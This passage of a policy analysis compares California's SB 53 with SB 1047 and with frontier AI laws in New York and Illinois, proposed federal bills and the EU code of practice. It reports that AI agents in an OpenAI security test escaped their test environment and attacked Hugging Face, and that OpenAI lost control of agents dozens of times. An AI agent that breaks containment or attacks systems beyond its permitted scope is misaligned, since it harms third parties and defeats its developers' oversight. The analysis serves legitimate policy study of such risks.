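| Board of Frontier Models | Nine members | None | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days | Kept, with a longer deadline and a narrower definition |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | Included | Kept |
| CalCompute | Included | Included | Kept |
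| Transparency report for each new model | Not required | Required | Added |
| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | Not required | Large developers send them to the state | Added |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | Reduced for the largest models |

The fines show how much lighter SB 53 is than SB 1047. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation that caused harm. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, though it doesn't require proof of harm and fines for several violations could add up.

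SB 53's changes don't match the reasons in Newsom's veto message. The bill kept SB 1047's computation threshold, even though Newsom had objected to regulating by the amount of computation. It dropped the requirements for audits, shutdown and reasonable care, which he had not specifically criticized. One explanation is that Wiener learned more from the companies' opposition than from the message. Another is that a crude threshold does less damage when it triggers a duty to publish than when it triggers liability. Both may be true, but someone relying on the message alone would have changed the threshold instead of the requirements that SB 53 dropped.

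### The first year in force

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had already broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was over whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because the law required so little. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

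This case points to a weakness in enforcing a law through companies' own plans. The more precise a company's plan is, the easier it is to show that the company broke it, so a cautious lawyer will advise keeping the plan vague unless regulators insist on detail.

SB 53 faced a more serious test in July, when AI agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the agents to hack as part of a security test, but not to break into another company's servers. Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. At a legislative hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

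The gap comes from SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception that a model uses to get around its developer's controls can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, to include a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of a developer's controls, as long as the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face attack met that last condition, but the attack fits SB 1047's definition much better than SB 53's.

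After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company had earlier opposed the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Vogel's California effect may explain part of this, since OpenAI was already rewriting its own safety rules. Still, the request is evidence that stricter duties had become easier to accept than in 2024.

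### The choices left to regulators

SB 53 left many practical questions open. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, argues that California's first answers to them will shape how it manages AI risk for years. The report discusses choices including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents.

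The choice of how much detail to require is especially likely to set an unintended precedent. If officials accept a two-page description of cybersecurity testing from one company, the next company will ask why it has to write twenty. Sorting incidents raises a different problem, because a low reporting threshold could overwhelm a small office with trivial faults, while a high one could exclude near misses that warn of something worse. The July attack suggests that the statute set the threshold too high, and officials can't lower it without the Legislature.

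The Carnegie report presents SB 53 as a response to what it calls an evidence dilemma, in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early or leave people unprotected if they wait. The law tries to address this by trusting companies to design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the results, and using what the state learns to write better rules. The report acknowledges that California still needs stronger outside evaluation and enough information about serious incidents.

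The paper is well informed but not independent of the policy it assesses. Cuéllar, who helped to lead the 2025 working group, co-wrote it and has since joined Anthropic. Another co-author has moved to the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports.

SB 53 has also had mixed results so far as a source of evidence. The incident that most changed the debate in 2026 became public without it. Officials may have learned more from the law than outsiders can see, because some of the information it collects is confidential. But the attorney general learned of many incidents by investigating. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the state's lawsuit, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

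### Does the suit against OpenAI rely on SB 53?

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The legal grounds listed at the top of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* are the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53.

The first of these laws forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second lets the state act against something that interferes with rights the public shares. Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, to require the surrender of any profits from them, and to impose a $2,500 penalty on each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The penalty per violation is far below SB 53's maximum.

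Some of the allegations sound close to what SB 53 forbids, but the law may not cover them. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. However, an internal policy is not necessarily part of a published framework, and a sandbox failure that injured nobody may not involve catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. The state did not need SB 53 to bring the case, but it could still use it, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another law as an unlawful practice.

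This supports Kohler and Klaus's point, made just after the veto, that AI developers already had legal duties to avoid harming others. If Bonta wins, the suit could become a more important precedent than SB 53 on how securely companies must test their models. Other states could then try similar claims under their own consumer protection and nuisance laws without first passing a frontier AI law. A loss would strengthen the case for writing specific duties into a statute.

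### A limit, a demand for evidence, or a delay?

For about two years, the veto limited what California would enact. Legislators had passed SB 1047 by a wide margin, but they have not overridden a governor's veto in more than four decades, so Wiener needed Newsom's signature. The next bill, SB 53, left out the duties that companies had fought hardest. *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a CalMatters story carried by Lost Coast Outpost, called it a compromise based on transparency instead of regulatory control.

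In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws setting standards for outside organisations that evaluate AI, though neither required companies to use these organisations. On 18 September he issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked state agencies to study a mandatory "kill switch" for frontier models, independent auditors inside AI laboratories, outside verification of safety frameworks, and a wider definition of reportable incidents. The first two resemble parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed.

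The agencies' recommendations, released on 18 November, went further still. The state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also described a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. SB 1047 had no similar provision. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

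If the Legislature passes the recommendations, the veto will seem only to have delayed SB 1047's shutdown and audit duties by a few years. For now the recommendations are just proposals, and the companies that opposed SB 1047 have time to fight them.

Newsom consulted experts again in 2026, but he held less firmly to the veto's demand for evidence before regulating. He gave the agencies only about two months to report, and he sought advice on requiring a kill switch without waiting for proof that one would work, although he also asked in the order whether it was feasible. A series of alarming incidents and public pressure had changed his position. This better supports the view that the veto postponed a decision until events forced one than the view that it made evidence a condition for regulating.

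### Did the extra year improve the law?

The case that it did starts with SB 53 becoming law. It protects people better than a stricter bill the governor wouldn't sign, and nobody has shown that he would have signed a stricter one in 2025. In the year between the veto and SB 53, California also got an expert report that people on both sides could cite. SB 53 also added a useful requirement that SB 1047 lacked, regular summaries of risks from internal use. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, so internal use was a good place to look for danger, even though the summaries didn't prevent the attack. Publishing safety plans before imposing detailed standards also lets the state compare companies' practices, which answers the critics' complaint that nobody knew in 2024 what good practice was.

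The other reading is that the year between the veto and SB 53 mainly gave opponents time to remove the parts that would have constrained them. SB 53 has no duty of care and no requirements for shutdown or audits, and by late 2026 the governor's own advisers wanted mandatory shutdown procedures and independent testing. The veto also delayed regulation, since SB 1047's first duties would have applied in 2025 and its audits would have started in 2026, the year of the attack. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's test environment was insecure, although audits often miss problems.

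On the provisions that mattered most in 2026, the extra year of study seems to have changed the law less than the companies' opposition did. The working group recommended independent assessment of models, and an intermediate version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but the September 2025 amendments removed that requirement. The weaker treatment of audits therefore didn't come from the evidence produced that year. That evidence probably influenced the transparency duties, which have the best claim of any part of the law to have improved.

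## How much of SB 53 have other lawmakers copied?

Two states, New York and Illinois, have followed California with frontier AI laws, and both laws repeat long stretches of SB 53 almost word for word. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, usually known as SB 315, on 6 July 2026.

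Some of the shared content is older than SB 53, so the overlap is weaker evidence of precedent value than it looks. New York's legislature passed RAISE before SB 53 contained its main safety duties, and leading AI companies were publishing safety plans before any state required them to. Working out what California contributed requires tracing each provision separately.

### New York replaced its own bill

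RAISE entered the New York Senate on 27 March 2025 and passed on 12 June, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S06953* (2025). SB 53 was then mostly a whistleblower bill, and Wiener did not propose its transparency duties until July. The bills were also quite different. RAISE would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that month, while SB 53 left release decisions to the developer.

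RAISE probably took its original coverage test from SB 1047, an earlier California bill. It first applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). SB 1047 used the same two thresholds. The operations threshold could have come from elsewhere, but a coincidental match on both is unlikely.

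Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. The law firm Davis Polk reports that Hochul made her approval conditional on amendments that brought RAISE closer to California's law.

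New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) amended the law by repealing the whole of the original article and replacing it with a new one, much of it from SB 53. There is little doubt that even the opening findings were copied, because they share arbitrary wording with California's. Both legislatures praised their own state's "remarkable public and private universities" and listed "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI, a more natural example for California than for New York.

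The new text was also weaker. It dropped the ban on risky releases and lowered the fines, and it lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts had included. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which opposed the stronger rules the sponsors wanted. SB 53's main effect in New York was to give Hochul a ready-made alternative to a stricter bill. She struck the deal before SB 53 took effect, so New York can't have learned from how the law worked in practice.

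SB 1047 can explain the early overlap between RAISE and SB 53 without either bill having copied the other, because it already included requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. RAISE could still have influenced SB 53, since Wiener added the transparency duties to his bill a few weeks after New York's legislature voted. But the findings in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), credit California's working group and legislative hearings and do not mention New York.

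### Illinois borrowed from both states

Illinois legislators had several designs to choose from in early 2026:

- Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced a bill so close to SB 53 that it included a public computing cluster called ILCompute, after California's CalCompute (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026)).
- Representative Daniel Didech proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which combined rules for chatbots with whistleblower protection and outside audits of large developers.
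- Senator Bill Cunningham's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have protected developers from liability for critical harms, unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly, in return for publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could meet the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules.

SB 315, which Didech and Edly-Allen sponsored, combines the first two approaches and leaves out ILCompute and the chatbot rules. Its core comes from California. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they "approach" ten topics, from cybersecurity to the risks of using models internally. New York tightened this by requiring them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's softer wording, so its drafters probably took this part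 from SB 53 or from a bill based on it.

The lawmakers drew on New York's law for enforcement. Both states make large developers register, pay a share of the cost of running the law, and name a first, second and third contact person. Both also penalise anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing, but neither law defines that term. Each defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", and someone apparently combined the two. The same mistake in both laws is strong evidence of copying.

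Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) somewhat overstates how much Illinois added. Of the three notable features it lists, only the annual outside audits are new. The other two are stronger internal reporting for whistleblowers and a ban on local AI rules. SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors. It also stops cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

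### The three laws compared

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, grouped the three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The laws agree closely on whom they cover and what companies must publish, but differ more on deadlines, penalties and outside checks.

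| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Copied |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Copied |
| Published safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027, "in detail" | From January 2028 | Copied, tightened in New York |
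| Report on each new model | Required | Required | Required, with machine-readable risk summaries | Copied, with an addition in Illinois |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Same | Same | Copied |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Deadline shortened |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 | Added in Illinois |
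| Whistleblower protection | Included | Not included | Included | Left out in New York |
| Registration and fees | None | Large developers | Large developers | Added in New York, copied in Illinois |
| Power to write further rules | Narrow | Broad | Narrow | Added in New York |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | None | None | Left out in both |
| Largest civil penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | Raised in New York, copied in Illinois |

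Some of these differences will matter less in practice than they appear to. All three laws define a critical safety incident the same way, so once the New York and Illinois laws apply, a company covered by all three will have to report any such incident to those two states within 72 hours and will gain little from the extra days California allows. For duties like this one, the strictest state can set the national standard in practice.

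SB 1047 had a 72-hour deadline, which California replaced with 15 days in SB 53. New York kept the 72 hours when it adopted the rest of California's text, and Illinois then chose 72 hours over California's 15 days. The 72-hour deadline is also familiar from data protection law, so the number alone doesn't prove that New York took it from SB 1047, but the original coverage test in New York's RAISE Act makes that more likely.

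### Illinois's annual audits

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls, describe any material departures from the law, and say whether the developer has substantially complied. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

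The audit checks compliance with a developer's plan rather than safety more broadly, so a developer could pass by following an undemanding plan. Audits would still make it harder for developers to ignore their published plans, which OpenAI was accused of doing in the first dispute over SB 53.

The audit requirement that Illinois enacted in SB 315 seems to have come partly from California's discarded drafts. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the audit clause cut from SB 53 would have had an auditor check whether a developer followed its own safety protocol, with the results going to the attorney general. Illinois lawmakers were already considering audits in Didech's earlier bill, before SB 315 took its final form, and they could also have found the idea in New York's early drafts.

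The companies' opposition had also weakened by then. In 2024 Anthropic argued that governments should work out a testing system gradually. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing and for blocking models that failed to meet high safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported SB 315.

Illinois may still struggle to find auditors. Its law requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI safety has nothing like the settled standards that accountants use. Business groups opposing a California bill described the AI auditing industry as almost non-existent. The 2028 start date leaves some time for somebody to write the standards.

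### Were California's September 2026 laws a response?

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a voluntary system for recognising independent verification organisations, which would assess whether AI systems are safe. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. The two laws look like a response to Illinois because together they supply some of what its audits need.

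The dates suggest that SB 813 wasn't copied from Illinois's SB 315. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) records that the bill cleared the California Senate's judiciary committee by 10 votes to 0 in April 2025, more than a year before Illinois's legislature passed SB 315. An earlier text of AB 1405, on LegiPlex, already provided for enrolling AI auditors. Senator Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author, credited the governor's expert panel in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* and didn't mention Illinois or New York. That credit is incomplete, because the bill was in committee before the panel published its final report.

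Illinois may still have helped SB 813 and AB 1405 pass. In July 2026 the Assembly committee described Illinois's audit duty at length and argued that California's lack of one mattered more as other states and the industry came to support outside evaluation. It noted that several California AI bills had once included audit requirements, but none had become law with them. It concluded that the main obstacle was uncertainty about who could audit, by what standards, and how to keep auditors independent. Both bills address that uncertainty.

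Illinois could more plausibly influence what California does next. In November 2026, Newsom's agencies recommended mandatory independent testing, and by then Illinois's governor had signed an audit requirement with the largest companies' support. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". She expected other states to copy California's new laws, and Virginia and Connecticut had already set up working groups or pilot programmes.

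### Attempts to override the states

Congress can pass a law that overrides state AI laws, which is called preemption. In May 2025, before any state had enacted a frontier AI law, the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July.

President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome. Its stated reason was that 50 different regulatory regimes would make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Hochul signed RAISE eight days later, as the law firm Alston & Bird points out.

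Copying partly answers the complaint about 50 regimes, since three states with nearly the same definitions are easier to deal with than three with separate designs. It doesn't address the objection that a few states are making policy for everyone else. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer accuse California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of imposing their will on the rest of the country. That objection becomes stronger as more states adopt California's text. Pritzker replied, according to the Daily Herald, that Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

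In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a plan for "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws, including SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, into federal law and then preempt the states (Institute for Security and Technology, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). SB 53 would then be a very influential precedent, but California could no longer improve on it.

California and New York let their officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its whole act, but only if that rule also requires outside audits at least as strict as its own. Companies that want one set of rules therefore have a reason to ask Congress for audits, though Congress can still override the Illinois law.

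### What the federal bills take from the states

Members of Congress borrowed heavily from the states in the first federal drafts. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large frontier developers to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year, and the Assembly committee noted that SB 813 used the same concept. The draft would have required more than Illinois does, because the organisation would also have judged whether a developer's framework was adequate.

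In July the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which required transparency and outside audits. As introduced, it would have blocked states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on frontier developers in transparency, auditing or incident reporting. The three state laws cover those subjects, so the bill would have adopted the states' approach while preventing states from developing it further.

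By early December 2026, Congress had three major frontier AI proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the revised FRONTIER Act no longer has its July preemption clause.

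Federal proposals differ in how far they depart from SB 53. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act stays closest, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

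The power to block a model goes well beyond SB 53's disclosure approach, and none of the three enacted state laws includes it. The original RAISE bill came closer with its ban on risky releases, but there is little reason to think Congress got the idea from New York. Amodei's essay used aviation regulation as its template, and anyone familiar with how drugs or aircraft are licensed could have had the same idea.

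### How much of this is California's doing?

Most of the shared wording came from California. New York deleted its own article and adopted SB 53's definitions, list of framework topics and $500 million revenue threshold. Illinois did much the same after considering alternatives. Both states' laws also include the requirement for regular summaries of risks from internal use, which Wiener added after SB 1047 failed.

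SB 53 is less clearly the source of the underlying duties. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that the threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in Biden's order. SB 1047 and RAISE also used it before SB 53 did. Published safety frameworks began as company practice, and SB 53's own findings say that major developers had already made them an industry best practice. New York's findings say the same. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists a Michigan bill among several built around such frameworks. Sarah Lightner, a Republican, had introduced that bill by July 2025, before SB 53 was in its final form. Even without SB 53, a state would probably have passed a law in 2026 requiring companies to publish their safety plans.

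Other states copied SB 53 partly because of lobbying for uniform rules, but the law itself determined the text they copied. The law firm Morrison Foerster expected New York's changes to ease compliance for companies operating in several states. But if California hadn't produced a text acceptable to those companies, they could have pressed for a different common text, or for none.

The evidence for shared drafters is weaker. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) names three advocacy groups as sponsors: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Such groups can carry a draft from one state to another, but they aren't needed to explain New York's copying, because SB 53's text was public and New York's governor had asked for it. One advocacy group, Fathom, may have mattered more in spreading the idea of independent verification organisations. It sponsored SB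 813, and the same unusual term appears in an Ohio bill and the Great American AI Act.

New York would probably have had some frontier AI law without SB 53, since its legislature had already passed a stricter bill, although Hochul might have vetoed it. SB 53's effect on New York therefore includes the loss of that bill's ban on risky releases. SB 53 influenced Illinois more, because the state's main frontier AI bills of 2026 came after it and drew heavily on it. All three states had Democratic governors and legislatures, which fits DellaVigna and Kim's finding that policies now spread mainly between states under the same party, though three states are too few to test it.

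New York and Illinois also copied California's mistake of defining a critical safety incident too narrowly, before the attack on Hugging Face exposed the gap in SB 53's definition. California and Illinois will need new legislation to widen it. New York gave its new AI office broad power to require further reports, so officials there may be able to ask for reports of near misses without new legislation.

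## What did the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI establish?

On 10 July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but it explains how companies can comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The code covers many of the same topics as SB 53 in more detail, and the AI Act carries larger fines than SB 53.

Other governments could copy the code's safety duties, or its method of writing rules with the companies those rules govern. The Commission gained powers to enforce the Act on 2 August 2026, and its first use of them may also set a precedent.

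### A voluntary code under a binding law

The AI Act requires every company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

Providers of the most capable models have further duties because the Act treats these models as posing systemic risk. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely. A provider whose model passes the 10^25 threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. Otherwise it must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack.

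EU law imposes a duty to "assess and reduce" risk without specifying which tests engineers should run. Lawmakers expected standards bodies to supply the detail eventually, and provided for a code to fill the gap until then. A company that signs the code follows its measures and sends the resulting documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The office can then check whether the company has kept to the code. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance some other way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

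The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with a company's legal duties. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could still expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The AI Act lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account.

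The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Companies generally have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

### Writing the rules with the companies

Drafting began in autumn 2024. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the work, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, more than 1,000 contributors took part, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and took comments on each. AI companies also had separate workshops with the chairs, and some civil society groups complained that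 this gave them privileged access.

The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. The final version came out ten weeks late, which left companies about three weeks to study it before their duties began.

The text changed a good deal along the way:

- The March draft dropped the numerical performance indicators that the December draft had included. It still contained 16 commitments on systemic risk, and the final version has ten, partly because the drafters merged some of them.
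- The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. The March draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider, and civil society groups objected. In the final version, companies must look for risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is not one of the four risks they must always assess.
- The March draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against whistleblowers. In the final version this is only an example of what a healthy safety culture looks like.

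The drafts show what changed but not who caused each change. Companies largely got the shorter, more flexible text they had wanted, but it kept the duties that would constrain them most, such as outside evaluation and a rule against releasing models with unacceptable risks.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, presented the companies' role as a strength. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the code is aligned with their needs," she said, in a statement quoted by ASIS International. A critic could cite the same sentence as evidence that the companies had too much influence. The argument for involving companies is that they know things about frontier models that officials don't, and are more likely to follow rules they helped write. The main weakness of this approach is that a company can press for changes to the drafts and then refuse to sign, as Meta did.

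Companies remained involved after the code was published. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. This gives companies a regular opportunity to influence how officials interpret vague terms such as "appropriate" safeguards.

The EU had used voluntary codes before, but online platforms wrote the 2018 code on disinformation themselves. Having independent experts draft the code for general-purpose AI was the more novel step. The Commission used a similar process for a code on labelling AI-generated content, which it began in November 2025. California, New York and Illinois used nothing like it for their frontier AI laws.

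### What the safety and security chapter requires

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. These providers start by writing a framework that divides each major risk into tiers according to what a model can do, describes the safeguards needed at each tier, and estimates when their models will reach the next one. They give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

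Companies must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Suppose a company's lowest risk tier for biological weapons covers models that only repeat textbook information, and the next tier covers models that give a novice real help. The company tests a new model, which falls just inside the lowest tier. The code still requires a safety margin, because tests may miss abilities that users later find. If the company can't justify the remaining risk as acceptable, it must add safeguards or hold the model back, and then assess it again. This rule applies to developing and using a model as well as releasing it.

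SB 53 has no such rule. But under the code, companies choose the tiers and decide what counts as acceptable, so a company could still write an undemanding plan. The code makes that harder by requiring frameworks to be "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond current best practice. A plan that was good enough in 2025 may therefore fall short in 2027. Officials still need enough expertise to judge whether a plan meets that standard.

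Companies must normally have independent experts evaluate a model before its release. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if they searched and couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a lot while there are few evaluators, and Illinois faces the same shortage for its audits. The AI Office has held a workshop on what qualifications and independence these evaluators should have.

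After release, companies must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

The company then writes a model report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model goes on sale. The report must explain why the company thinks the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so that officials can check the company's interpretation of the results. Companies must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

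The deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm:

| What the model contributed to | Days to send a first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| A person's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 |

Under the code, loss of control over a model is reportable if it leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, even without the injury that SB 53 requires. This made a difference in July 2026. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below their reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU of it under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

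The chapter's security rules also anticipated this kind of event. At a minimum, companies must defend their models against a group of about ten professional hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. They must also guard against insider threats, which the code defines to include AI models.

The code requires less public disclosure than SB 53 does. Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They give most of the detail to the AI Office in confidence. Lawmakers elsewhere can copy the code's text but will find it harder to learn from what companies disclose under it.

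The drafters worried that the chapter would cover too many companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written it for about 5 to 15 companies. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better test. If the Commission does neither, rules meant for a few of the largest developers will apply to many others. A government that copied both the chapter and the threshold would have the same problem.

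### Who signed, and who refused?

The Commission's first list of signatories, on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as small firms that build nothing near the frontier. The number of signatories therefore matters less than which of the few leading developers are missing.

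Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but that the copyright provisions were overreach and other parts would harm innovation. Its partial signature suggests that companies found other parts of the code harder to accept than the safety duties. xAI still has to comply with the Act's transparency and copyright rules by other means.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the AI Act required. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

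Meta's objection about scope has some merit. The Act has only a few lines on assessing risk, while the chapter runs to dozens of pages and specifies details like how many test samples to submit. But companies that dislike the details can choose another method, though they must then prove to the AI Office that it works. It is harder to argue that the code is forced on companies when one as large as Meta declined to sign it and can still sell its models in Europe.

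### Has the code had an influence outside Europe?

Soon after the code was published, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the safety chapter might indicate which norms would shape expectations for frontier AI worldwide. So far, the evidence for this "Brussels effect", in which EU rules influence practice elsewhere, is stronger in company documents than in laws.

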